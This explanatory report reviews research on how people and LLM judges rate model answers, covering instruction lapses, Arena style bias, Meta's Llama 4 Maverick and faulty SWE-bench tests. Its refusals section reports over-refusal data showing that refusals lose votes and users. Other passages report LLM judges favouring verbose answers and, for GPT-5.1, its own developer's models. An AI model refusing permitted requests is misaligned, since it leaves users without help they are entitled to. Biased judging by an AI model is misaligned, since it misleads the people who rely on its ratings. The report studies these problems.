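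An automatic check can also record a lapse that a reader would not notice. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro met every constraint in 39.4% of its responses. Only 46.9% of its responses marked the final answer with the tags the checker needed. In the rest, the checker also applied the constraints to the model's reasoning, so a good final answer could fail.

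### Constraints dropped during a conversation

Xu and colleagues found little sign that models drop constraints in long conversations because they forget them. Models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones, and conversation length had no detectable effect.

Models can violate more constraints when a user keeps pressing them to improve their work. Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with five to eight hard constraints each. Over six turns, a simulated user made demands such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". People who checked a sample of the final proposals found at least one violated constraint in 7.7% of those written in a single turn and 36.6% of those written under pressure. The proposals followed the brief more closely when the user wrote only "Continue" for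 the same number of turns than when the user made demands.

The models could still state the rules they were breaking. In separate calls that did not affect the conversation, Kruthof asked them to repeat the original constraints, and they did so almost perfectly. This rules out the explanation that the constraints had become inaccessible, but it doesn't test memory, because the brief was still in their context.

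When a later request conflicts with an earlier one, it may be unclear whether the model has made a mistake. A user who sets a budget and then asks for a component that would exceed it may be willing to spend more, or may have forgotten the budget. A good response would point out the conflict, but a rater who reads only the last message won't know there was one.

### Refusals

Public voters strongly disfavor refusals. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) used software to classify the answers in 49,938 single-turn comparisons from Arena. The classification distinguished ethical refusals, which cite harm, law or morality, from technical refusals, which cite a limitation such as having no access to current news. Pasch then had two LLM judges decide the same comparisons.

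| Type of answer | Wins with Arena voters | Wins with GPT-4o | Wins with Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 46% | 50% |
| Answer with an ethical caveat | 38% | 46% | 49% |
| Answer with a technical caveat | 30% | 43% | 44% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 27% | 24% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 31% | 27% |

Voters called far more ties than the LLM judges, which lowers all the percentages in their column. Excluding ties, technical refusals win 26% of the time with voters, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama, so people and judges roughly agree. Ethical refusals win 14% of the time with voters, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama. Even after adjusting for length and for whether the other answer was also a refusal, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the win rate by 32 percentage points with voters and 12 with GPT-4o.

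When a model refuses a request, a weaker model that answers can easily win the vote, and it deserves to when the request was harmless. But a voter who wanted instructions for a crime would also mark down a refusal. Pasch did not separate harmless requests from dangerous ones and takes no position on whether the people or the judges were right, so the votes alone don't show how often the weaker model deserved to win. Raters given different instructions can prefer refusals, as Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF.

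How a model responds seems to influence people more than why the user asked. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), the type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found the response, while the user's intent accounted for 0.04%. Tone may be part of the problem with refusals. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) examined 3,200 responses and found that most models justify refusals on ethical grounds, which shifts the blame onto the user.

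Chat logs also suggest that refusals put people off. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, searched public logs for near-identical prompts that the same model had sometimes answered and sometimes refused. Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The prompts all carried some sign of risk, and many of the models date from 2023 and 2024. Users may also keep chatting when they are dissatisfied, and Kireyev attributes one apparent increase in continued chatting to users who kept retrying the request.

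People may even prefer a wrong answer to no answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people responses to general questions on subjects such as health and law. The responses included correct answers, deliberately false answers and, in most groups, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Explaining a refusal helped only when refusals were rare. Raters could therefore prefer a weaker model that guesses to a stronger one that declines when unsure.

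Newer LLM judges' preferences are closer to people's, though some differences remain. Wedgwood and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave about four points less credit than people did for fulfilling a potentially sensitive request, while GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were closer to the human figure. GPT-5.1 also chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 points more often than people did. In about a quarter of the cases where it chose an OpenAI answer and people did not, one answer fulfilled a harmful request and the other refused it. GPT-5.1's apparent preference for OpenAI's models may therefore partly reflect a different standard for refusals.

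### Lapses that raters overlook

A rater can notice a refusal immediately, but has to count words to discover that a caption is 15 words too long. Other lapses are even harder to spot. As Kruthof points out, a code change that breaks a requirement can fail a test, while a plan that exceeds its budget still looks complete.

LLM judges miss many such lapses. People and an LLM judge each checked 486 constraints in Kruthof's proposals one at a time. People marked 27 as violated, and the judge marked none. Including constraints that a proposal had only stretched, people flagged 61 and the judge flagged 26. Jeong and colleagues also found a judge that described flaws correctly and still chose the flawed responses.

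There is less direct evidence about people. Kruthof's human raters had a list of constraints to check, but someone choosing between two chat answers has no such list. Annotators comparing code have missed requirements stated in the prompt. A hired rater also has less reason to care about a word limit than the person who has to fit the caption on a poster. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors may have misunderstood what the original users wanted.

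Lapses that raters overlook can leave the overall inversion rate almost unchanged. In the invented case above, raters always chose the compliant answer when only one model complied. Suppose instead that they miss half of those lapses, and that when they miss one they prefer the stronger model 75% of the time, as usual. The weaker model's share of wins falls only from 29.5% to about 27%, but an answer that breaks an instruction now beats one that obeys it in about 8% of all comparisons. The stronger model wins most of these, so a search for inversions would miss them.

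### When a lapse should decide the comparison

One view is that raters should put explicit instructions first, because the user knows what the answer is for and a rater usually does not. If a program will read the output, a friendly opening sentence can make it unusable. A rater who overlooks missed instructions whenever an answer seems clever is putting their own preference ahead of the user's request. Clear requirements may also make labels more consistent. *HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared each rater's choice with the majority of three others. The two matched 74% of the time on questions about numerical data and 72% on questions about a supplied text, but only 60% on open questions.

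The other view is that instructions are a means to an end and some matter much less than others. Few people would reject an excellent 31-word caption for a dull one that kept to a 30-word limit. Most of the lapses that Claude Opus 4.6 found as judge in Kruthof's study stretched a constraint rather than violating it outright. GDPval's experts did not put instructions above everything else either. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best overall results and was particularly strong in layout, even though GPT-5 had fewer instruction failures.

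OpenAI had its InstructGPT contractors put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Equally careful raters could therefore give the same pair of answers opposite labels, so annotation guidelines need to specify how much priority to give to following instructions.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (Lee, Lee and Chang, 2026) found that ambiguous or incomplete prompts tend to produce few good answers to choose from. If a prompt asks for a "short" summary of a long contract, 80 words and 200 words can both be reasonable, and a rater who penalises either for its length is enforcing a limit the user never set.

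When a response misses an explicit and feasible instruction, it makes sense to compare the work needed to fix it with the seriousness of the other answer's weaknesses. Model A's caption needs 15 words removed, while model B's is slightly plain, so B is the better choice. If B had said that bread goes stale because mould dries it out, A would be better, because the teacher can shorten a correct caption in a minute but might put a false one on the wall without noticing.

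## Length and formatting

Most prompts don't set a word limit, so the rater has to decide how much an answer should contain. The rater may prefer a weaker model's longer response because it covers something the stronger model left out, or just because it looks like more work went into it. Length can also hurt a stronger model's response if the rater stops reading before reaching the useful part.

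### What makes an answer longer

Suppose someone asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk, and a model replies:

> Lower it into boiling water and cook it for 11 minutes.

The model could add a relevant detail, such as "Then cool it in cold water, or the yolk will keep cooking," which will give a cook who follows it a better egg. Or it could add padding, such as "Boiling an egg is simple, but getting the timing right really matters." Each addition has 12 words and brings the answer to 23, so a regression on word count cannot distinguish the two longer answers. The model could also put "11 minutes" in bold under a heading, which changes the visual structure but hardly affects the length.

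In practice, longer answers tend to have more relevant detail, more padding and more visual structure, so one can rarely tell from a vote which of these the rater liked.

*Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) describes a test by Zheng and colleagues that isolated the effect of repetition. They lengthened list answers by repeating items, then asked LLM judges to compare the longer versions with the originals. The padded lists fooled GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 more than 90% of the time, but GPT-4 less than 10% of the time.

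### Longer answers in the HH-RLHF data

GPT-4 could resist plain repetition but still favoured longer answers. Saito and colleagues compared the choices of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 with those of the human raters in HH-RLHF. The raters tended to prefer longer answers, and both models preferred them more strongly. The models usually agreed with people who had chosen the longer answer, but mostly picked the longer answer even when people had chosen the shorter one. On the team's bias score, where zero means that a model matches people equally well in both situations, GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

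Those judges are now obsolete, but in Jahan and colleagues' dataset the later model GPT-4o also tended to choose the longer answer when it disagreed with people.

The HH-RLHF comparison measures how far the judges' preferences differed from those of humans, who may themselves have favoured length for good or bad reasons. In *Language Model Council*, Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024) had 20 language models write advice on 100 personal dilemmas, with a suggested limit of 250 words, and then judge one another's advice. Gemini 1.5 Pro came last, with an average of 115 words, while its predecessor, Gemini 1.0 Pro, averaged 228 words and came fourth. Longer answers did better overall, but length no longer had a significant effect once the researchers excluded the models that had stopped well short of the limit. This suggests that much of the apparent preference for length came from judges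 marking down answers that were too short.

### Arena's style coefficients

Arena has the largest body of human evidence on length. In *Does style matter?* (August 2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, tried to explain why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. LMSYS added the number of tokens, headings, lists and bold passages in each answer to the Bradley–Terry regression. As in the earlier length example, the regression measured each difference relative to the two answers' total, so a 20-token difference counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

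In April 2025 LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* repeated the exercise with tone and emoji added. The table gives the coefficients from both.

| Style feature | August 2024, all four features | August 2024, formatting only | April 2025, with tone and emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | left out | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.044 | 0.029 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.056 | 0.014 |

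LMSYS normalised the differences before fitting. If that means dividing each by its standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than the other has its odds of winning multiplied by e^0.249, or 1.28. If two models were otherwise evenly matched, the one with the longer answer would get 56% of the votes. A model with that advantage in every comparison would gain about 43 Elo points, more than the gap between first and eighth place on Arena in November 2026.

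Formatting matters much less once length is in the regression. The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031, because answers with lists also tend to be long, so the list coefficient in the formatting-only regression includes some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length falls only from 0.267 to 0.249 when formatting is added. LMArena (2025) found the style coefficients fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025.

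Tone had a smaller effect than length. In April 2025 the coefficient for a very positive tone was about an eighth of the one for length, and emoji had almost no effect. In the raw votes, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure doesn't control for which models wrote the very positive answers. Arena also found that very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users had asked the model to insult them.

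### GPT-4o mini and the models that rose

Before the adjustment, GPT-4o mini shared sixth place with several other models, among them Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The adjustment moved them seven places apart.

| Model | Unadjusted rank | Length held constant | Formatting held constant | Both held constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
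| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On prompts that LMSYS classed as hard, GPT-4o mini fell from fourth to eleventh and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first. LMSYS reported that Llama 3.1 405B also rose substantially, but it stayed sixth overall and gained one place on hard prompts when both length and formatting were held constant.

These shifts suggest that GPT-4o mini won many of its votes against stronger models through length and layout. They don't establish that the voters were wrong, because the length coefficient includes the value of any useful material in the extra words. LMSYS acknowledged this, giving the example of a reasoning question where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and better. It hoped to run randomised trials, which could settle the matter by changing length alone.

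### Why Llama 3 ranked so high

A few months earlier, Meta's Llama 3 70B had reached the top group of Arena's English leaderboard, level with larger proprietary models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) investigates why, using Llama 3's battles against five top-ranked models.

Llama 3's win rate depended heavily on the kind of prompt. It won about 60% of the time on open-ended creative requests, such as the first chapter of a novel, and did worst on mathematics and translation. Arena also scored 1,000 prompts on seven signs of difficulty, such as how specific the request was. As the score rose, Llama 3's win rate against the top three models fell from more than 50% to just over 40%. Removing duplicate prompts and giving every voter equal weight, to correct for a few very active ones, barely changed the result.

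Llama 3's answers were also friendlier, more excited and more conversational than its rivals'. These traits were only slightly more common in the battles it won, so tone probably explains less of its success than the mix of prompts. If half of Arena's visitors had switched from story prompts to algebra prompts, Llama 3 would have ranked lower even with the same tone.

In one published battle, a user asked for an explanation of entropy using only words that begin with A or T. Llama 3 opened with "What an intriguing inquiry!", which breaks the rule three times in four words, and broke it repeatedly after that. GPT-4 Turbo broke it with its first word, "Entropy". The voter chose Llama 3. Neither answer followed the instruction, so the voter had to decide on something else, and Llama 3's cheerful opening may have helped.

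### When raters prefer the shorter answer

In one battle from the same collection, the longer response lost. A user asked for the name of the idea that "you are right until you are proven wrong". Llama 3 answered in about 170 words, offering the presumption of innocence, a list of three more terms and general advice about keeping an open mind. The voter chose Claude 3 Opus, which used about 150 words in plain paragraphs to give two terms and explain what they have in common. The user wanted a name, and each extra term made it less clear which one to use.

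Other evidence also suggests that the preferred length depends on the task. The raters who liked detailed travel suggestions in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* preferred short answers to some other questions, such as mathematics problems. Readers who can check a result need only enough working to do so. In the regression by Jahan and colleagues, completeness and conciseness both had positive weights, which suggests that people on Reddit and Stack Exchange prefer the more concise of two equally complete explanations. The tentative finding that Reddit voters prefer shorter academic advice than GPT-5.1 does would fit this pattern.

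Expertise and reading time probably also affect how readers judge length, although none of these studies gave the same answers to experts and novices, or to hurried and patient readers. A specialist can skip the background that a beginner needs. Voters on Arena can skim two answers before choosing one, while someone who has to act on an answer must read it properly, so votes may understate the drawbacks of length.

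A stronger model could lose comparisons by putting its main point too late in its answer. Suppose it wins 70% of comparisons among raters who read both answers to the end, but 30% of raters stop before reaching its main point, which comes after several paragraphs of background. If 80% of the raters who stop early choose the weaker model, the weaker model wins 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 80%, or 45%, of all comparisons, compared with 30% if every rater read to the end. Moving the main point to the first sentence would recover most of the loss without shortening the answer.

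### Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an Arena score of 1,417, which put it above GPT-4o and slightly below Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. Testers then discovered that the version on Arena differed from the one Meta had released.

Within days, Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles and said in a statement, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference". Arena also promised to add the released version and tighten its policies. Meta's launch text, which Willison also quoted, did attribute the score to "an experimental chat version", but a reader could easily have missed what that meant.

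The Decoder (2025) reported that the released version ranked 32nd by 12 April. It also cautioned that many models' scores were close, and that the older Qwen 2.5 then ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When scores are close, a drop of many places can correspond to a modest change in win rate.

The experimental version fell when LMArena adjusted for length, formatting, tone and emoji, so style accounts for at least part of its success. xAI's Grok-3 also fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. A developer who optimises a model for raters can evidently gain votes through presentation. People who enjoy a lively explanation get something they value, so this is not fraud in itself. The problem was that developers who chose a model by its Arena score would have downloaded one that wrote differently.

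### The Leaderboard Illusion

Maverick's experimental version was one of many that Meta had tried. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records covering 2 million Arena battles and identified 27 private Meta variants on the site in the run-up to Llama 4. A developer could test such variants anonymously, see their scores and publish only the best. The team argued that this inflated the ratings of the few companies that did it most. Many of the team worked at Cohere, which competes with those companies on Arena, and they disclose this in the paper. They began the study after noticing that Arena was showing a Cohere model to voters less often than its proprietary rivals.

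Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck. If 27 variants are equally good and each score has a standard error of 6 points, the highest score will average about 12 points too high. In its reply, Arena put the effect at around 11 points after 50 tests of 3,000 votes each, and pointed out that it disappears as new votes come in. It objected to a claimed boost of more than 100 points, which came from a simulation whose spread the researchers had chosen themselves.

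Arena's answer is persuasive about luck. Arena also argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, but it counts a model as better if it wins more votes. If a company's variants differ in length and tone, choosing the winner selects the length and tone that voters like, and fresh votes will confirm the choice. This seems a more serious concern than luck for anyone who reads the ranking as a measure of capability.

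The two sides also disagreed about data. Companies receive conversations from the models they test, and Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. To test the effect of such data, they raised its share of a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objected, fairly, that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an LLM judge, with no human votes. The experiment shows that a model can learn to score higher with that judge, and *Style Outweighs Substance* found that LLM judges' preferences don't correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

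One dispute was mostly about what counts as an open model. Arena said that open models took part in 40.9% of battles and criticized the paper for reporting 8.8%. The paper's figure of 8.9% covered only fully open-source models. It counted models with downloadable weights, such as Llama, separately at 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish the score of every variant and to cap private testing, for example at three variants at a time. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy in force on 30 April 2026, companies can still test multiple variants and receive the results privately. Arena marks the score of such a model as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public release. A company that offers a model on Arena before releasing it must confirm in writing that the released version will be identical, and Arena removes the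 model if the two differ. That rule addresses the substitution in the Llama 4 case, but it still lets companies release whichever variant voters like best.

### How Arena treats style in late 2026

Arena still adjusts for style, and its FAQ lists style control among the uses of its rating formula. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for style. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 the site made the ordinary formula, without style control, the default for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there, which implies that style control was the default elsewhere. The setting matters when converting scores into inversion rates because a gap between style-controlled scores predicts votes between answers of similar length and layout, and the actual votes may split quite differently.

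In July 2026 Arena argued that good formatting and prose are part of communicating well. It was more worried that a polished answer could hide errors, so it introduced an optional factuality ranking. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* lists this ranking among the leaderboard's "Corrections". Search agents check the factual claims in a sample of answers. By default, the result counts for 25% of the combined score and human votes for the other 75%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fall sharply as the weight on factuality rises.

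Arena warns that a long answer full of facts can win a vote by seeming comprehensive while introducing errors. In Arena's data on ordinary chat, models made about five checkable claims per answer, and 87% of the claims were true. At that rate, if errors were independent, about half of answers with five claims would contain no false ones, compared with about a quarter of answers with ten.

The factuality ranking doesn't directly penalise that growth, because it compares the average truthfulness of the claims in each answer. An answer with ten claims that are each 92% likely to be true ranks above one with two claims that are each 90% likely to be true, even though the longer answer contains more false claims on average (0.8 versus 0.2).

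## Code answers and flawed test cases

Code ought to be easier to judge than prose because a rater can run it, but the test cases programmers usually use to check code can be wrong. Each test case pairs an input with the output that correct code should give. If a model includes a wrong test in its answer, correct code can look broken to the rater. Wrong tests in a benchmark can also make a rater's sound choice look like a mistake.

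### A wrong test inside the answer

Suppose a user asks for a Python function that returns the median of a list. The stronger model, by benchmark accuracy, writes:

```python
def median(values):
    s = sorted(values)
    n = len(s)
    if n % 2 == 1:
        return s[n // 2]
    return (s[n // 2 - 1] + s[n // 2]) / 2

assert median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3
```

The function is correct. When a list has an even number of values, the median is the mean of the middle two, so the median of 1, 2, 3, 4 is 2.5. The last line is a test, and its expected value of 3 is wrong. When the rater runs the code, Python compares 2.5 with 3 and stops with an error. The weaker model's answer is shorter and has no test:

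```python
def median(values):
    return sorted(values)[len(values) // 2]
```

This function runs without an error, so a rater who checks only for that will choose it. But it gives wrong answers for most lists of even length, because it returns the upper of the two middle values. For 1, 2, 3, 4, it returns 3. A careful rater who ran the first model's test on both functions would see the correct function fail and this one pass.

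A rater who spots the bad test should still prefer the first answer, because deleting one line fixes it and the weaker model's function is wrong. Choosing the weaker model's answer would be easier to defend if its function had also been correct, since the bad test does cause trouble. If a user pastes the first answer into a program, it crashes, and the user has to work out whether the function or the test is at fault. That takes a minute for a function that computes a median and could take much longer for one that calculates tax.

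A test with a wrong expected value may still help the stronger model with raters who only read the code, since including a test makes an answer look careful. It hurts the model when a rater runs the test and it fails. The risk grows with the number of tests. If each expected value has a 2% chance of being wrong, an answer with five tests has about a 10% chance of including at least one that fails on correct code. A model that writes no tests avoids this risk, even if its functions are worse.

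The two developer studies discussed next didn't count wrong tests in answers or measure how those tests affected votes, so they can't show how common this problem is.

### How well developers judge code

In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years' experience, to choose the better program in each of a series of pairs. A tool had already established which was better. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided the result.

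Each of the 660 correctness pairs contained a human-written solution and a model's solution that had failed a test. For 352 efficiency pairs, the researchers counted each program's processor instructions. For 207 security pairs, they used a static analyser, which searches code for known weaknesses without running it. They removed comments from the code and counted a tie as half a correct answer. They also reported how much of each score came from ties, so readers can tell undecided developers from mistaken ones.

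| Property | Accuracy, with ties as half | Chose the better program | No clear choice | Chose the worse program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 84.9% | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Efficiency | 74.9% | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
| Security | 59.7% | 22.7% | 73.9% | 3.4% |

Developers scored low on security mainly because they saw no difference in about three quarters of pairs. They seldom chose the vulnerable program. If forced to pick, they would have had to decide on something else, such as readability, and the secure program would have had no advantage. They made more real mistakes on efficiency, choosing the slower program in a fifth of pairs.

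Each developer spent 6.8 minutes on average on a correctness pair and about 9 minutes on an efficiency or security pair. A visitor to a public voting site is unlikely to spend that long, so public votes on code are probably less accurate.

The developers made some mistakes even when they took their time. One task was to write a function that splits text at spaces, or at commas if there are no spaces. If there are neither, the function should count the lower-case letters in odd positions of the alphabet, with "a" as position 0. All three developers spent six to eight minutes each on the task, but they missed the word "lower-case" and chose the wrong program. Two of them said they were very confident. The language models that judged the same pair accounted for the requirement. The project page for *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* suggests that the developers liked the simpler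 code.

In another pair, the task was to count the even and odd digits of a number. All three developers rated the two programs a tie, but one program's loop ran only while the number was above zero, so it reported no digits for 0, which has one even digit. A rater who thought to try 0 could find that fault in seconds.

The developers did much better on correctness than the models of the time, the best of which scored 68.9%. Those models are long out of date.

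### What developers and LLM judges value in code

Two programs can both work but differ in ways that matter to the person who will maintain them. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' choices with those of 13 automated judges in three settings. Its method, TRACE, uses a language model to list the ways in which pairs of answers differ, such as clarity or error handling, and to score each pair on them. It then fits one regression to the developers' choices and one to each judge's.

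The chat examples came from Arena. The code completions came from Copilot Arena, an extension for the VS Code editor that offers two ways to continue the user's code and inserts the one the user picks. The third set contained edits that users had requested to a selected piece of code. Raters of completions and edits are working on the file themselves, which gives them a good reason to choose well, but they may also be in a hurry. Mittal and colleagues kept only completions where the user had picked the second suggestion, because some people may accept the first without looking at the other.

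The judges were poor at predicting the developers' choices. Even after the researchers discarded verdicts that changed when they swapped the two answers, the best judge for each setting matched the developer in 68% of completions, 67% of chats and 56% of edits. Human annotators did better, though only slightly in chats. In samples of 30 examples per setting, their majority matched the developer in 83% of completions, 70% of chats and 67% of edits. Outsiders apparently have trouble seeing some of what decides a developer's choice, such as the conventions of a project or what the developer plans to write next.

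In completions, the judges tended to put more weight than developers did on working logic and less on explicit, clear code. One pair of completions calculated, for each day, how long a stock price had gone without being higher. The developer chose the version that wrote out the first day's value separately, but five of the eight judges with a consistent verdict preferred the version that handled every day in one loop. In chat, judges gave more credit than developers did for explaining the code and less for details specific to the user's problem.

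Mittal and colleagues also describe an edit where the developer chose the version with more comments and less error handling, while the judge chose the more robust version with fewer comments. This single example doesn't show that developers in general dislike robust code, but it suggests one way a stronger model can lose. A developer who asks for a small change may not want ten lines of checks for inputs that can never occur in that program, and a rater who knows the program can tell whether those inputs could occur.

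The estimates are fairly rough because each setting has about 500 examples, and a language model assigned the trait scores. The results are more useful for finding reasons why developers and judges disagree than for measuring each reason precisely.

### Running the code before judging

In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) tested how much running code helps annotators, in this case language models rather than people, pick the correct program from a pair. For each of 310 competition-level problems from the APPS programming dataset, they paired a known correct solution with a failed program by GPT-4. The models chose the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time without running the code, and about 71% to 72% of the time when they could run it.

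The first set of scores was worse than chance, probably because the programs differed in more than correctness. GPT-4 had written every wrong program, while the correct ones already existed. The annotators were all OpenAI models, and Findeis and colleagues suggest that they may have favoured code that resembled their own. The experiment therefore shows that running the code can overcome a strong misleading preference, but the size of the improvement may differ when models wrote both programs.

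Code execution made the annotators less accurate on simpler problems. GPT-4-class models already chose correctly more than 97% of the time on pairs from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, and running code reduced accuracy by up to 9%. Findeis and colleagues suspect that noise from the execution process caused the drop. The tool they used could write its own tests, so one possible source of that noise is a wrong expected value, like the 3 in the median example.

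People may also benefit from running code, but the study of 18 developers doesn't measure how much, because it had no comparison group without that option. The developers mentioned in their notes that they could check correctness by testing programs by hand.

### Benchmark tests that reject correct code

SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, measures how well models repair real software. Each task gives the model a Python project and a description of a problem, usually a report from the code-hosting site GitHub. The model writes a change to the code, called a patch, and an automatic grader runs hidden tests on it. The tests come from the change that originally fixed the problem. Programmers wrote them to check that fix and had no reason to allow for every other fix that would work.

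*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a web framework. A date selector crashed when a request contained an extremely large year, month or day, and the reporter asked for the crash to be fixed. The hidden test requires the selector to return exactly "0-0-0", which the bug report never mentions. A patch that returns the submitted values, as the selector already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test. A developer could have good reasons to prefer that patch to one that returns "0-0-0", but a researcher who relied on the test would count that preference as an error.

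OpenAI tried to remove such tasks in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. The 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) described an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, which its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each one. OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but retracted that recommendation in July in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after finding similar faults there.

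Aggarwal and Hu checked both benchmarks with two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. They gave the models only the task description and the tests, and counted a task as too strict when both models labeled it that way. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired SWE-bench Pro, using software agents and a human auditor to find faults. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined SWE-Gym, a set of similar tasks for training models. Its auditors had to produce an alternative fix and run it to show that the tests rejected it.

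| Source | Tasks examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 hard tasks in SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions |
| Aggarwal and Hu | all 500 in SWE-bench Verified | 23% had tests that were too strict |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro | 27.4% broken according to software agents, 34.1% according to engineers |
| Aggarwal and Hu | the same 731 tasks | 35% had tests that were too strict |
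| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | the same 731 tasks | 66% needed repair or removal |
| *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* | 2,265 tasks in SWE-Gym | 48% had tests that rejected a reasonable fix |

These percentages measure different things. The 59.4% is 82 of the 138 tasks that a strong model had trouble with, where faults are most likely. Those 82 tasks are 16% of the full 500. Of the 138, 35.5% had tests that required a particular implementation, 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out, and 5.1% had other faults. The 66% for SWE-bench Pro covers many kinds of defect, including descriptions that gave away parts of the solution. The new version drops 89 tasks and repairs the other 391.

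There is good evidence that strict tests reject many correct patches. The 30 best systems on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the tasks that Aggarwal and Hu flagged and 88% of the rest. The flagged tasks might have been harder, so the researchers had a language model loosen the strict tests and then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Some of these may have passed only because the loosened tests were too easy, since 29% of failed patches also passed when the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged.

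METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found this problem much less often. It asked maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 31 patches that had failed the tests. The patches covered 27 tasks, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one of them. With so few tasks, the true rate could easily be several times higher. The maintainers also judged whether they would accept a patch into their project, which is a stricter standard than whether it works.

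Even if strict tests are common, they may not change which model scores higher. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, studied tests that depend on names or file paths that the task description never gives. In the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 of the 98 tasks contained such a test. Removing those tests changed scores within projects but left the leaderboard's ranking largely unchanged. That is somewhat reassuring for comparing models, but it doesn't help a researcher who uses the tests to decide which of two particular answers was better.

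Strict tests can also reward a model for reproducing a fix from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. One of them required a new option named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of Django that had introduced an option with that name. Another model might fix the problem equally well but fail the tests because it used a different name. A rater comparing the two patches has no reason to care about the name unless other code depends on it.

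### Benchmark tests that accept wrong code

A test suite can also be too lax. In 2023, EvalPlus added many more tests to HumanEval and a similar set of exercises, MBPP. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase at 80 times. The added tests exposed programs that had passed only because the original tests left out difficult inputs. Liu and colleagues used the extended sets for their correctness pairs, so some of the model-written programs counted as wrong in those pairs had subtle bugs.

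Yu and colleagues also strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for parts of the code that the existing tests never reached. Then they had it write patches that were wrong but still passed, and add tests to catch them. They also tried to remove tests that depended on one particular fix. The top 30 systems had produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests, and 2,184 of these, about one in five, failed the stronger ones.

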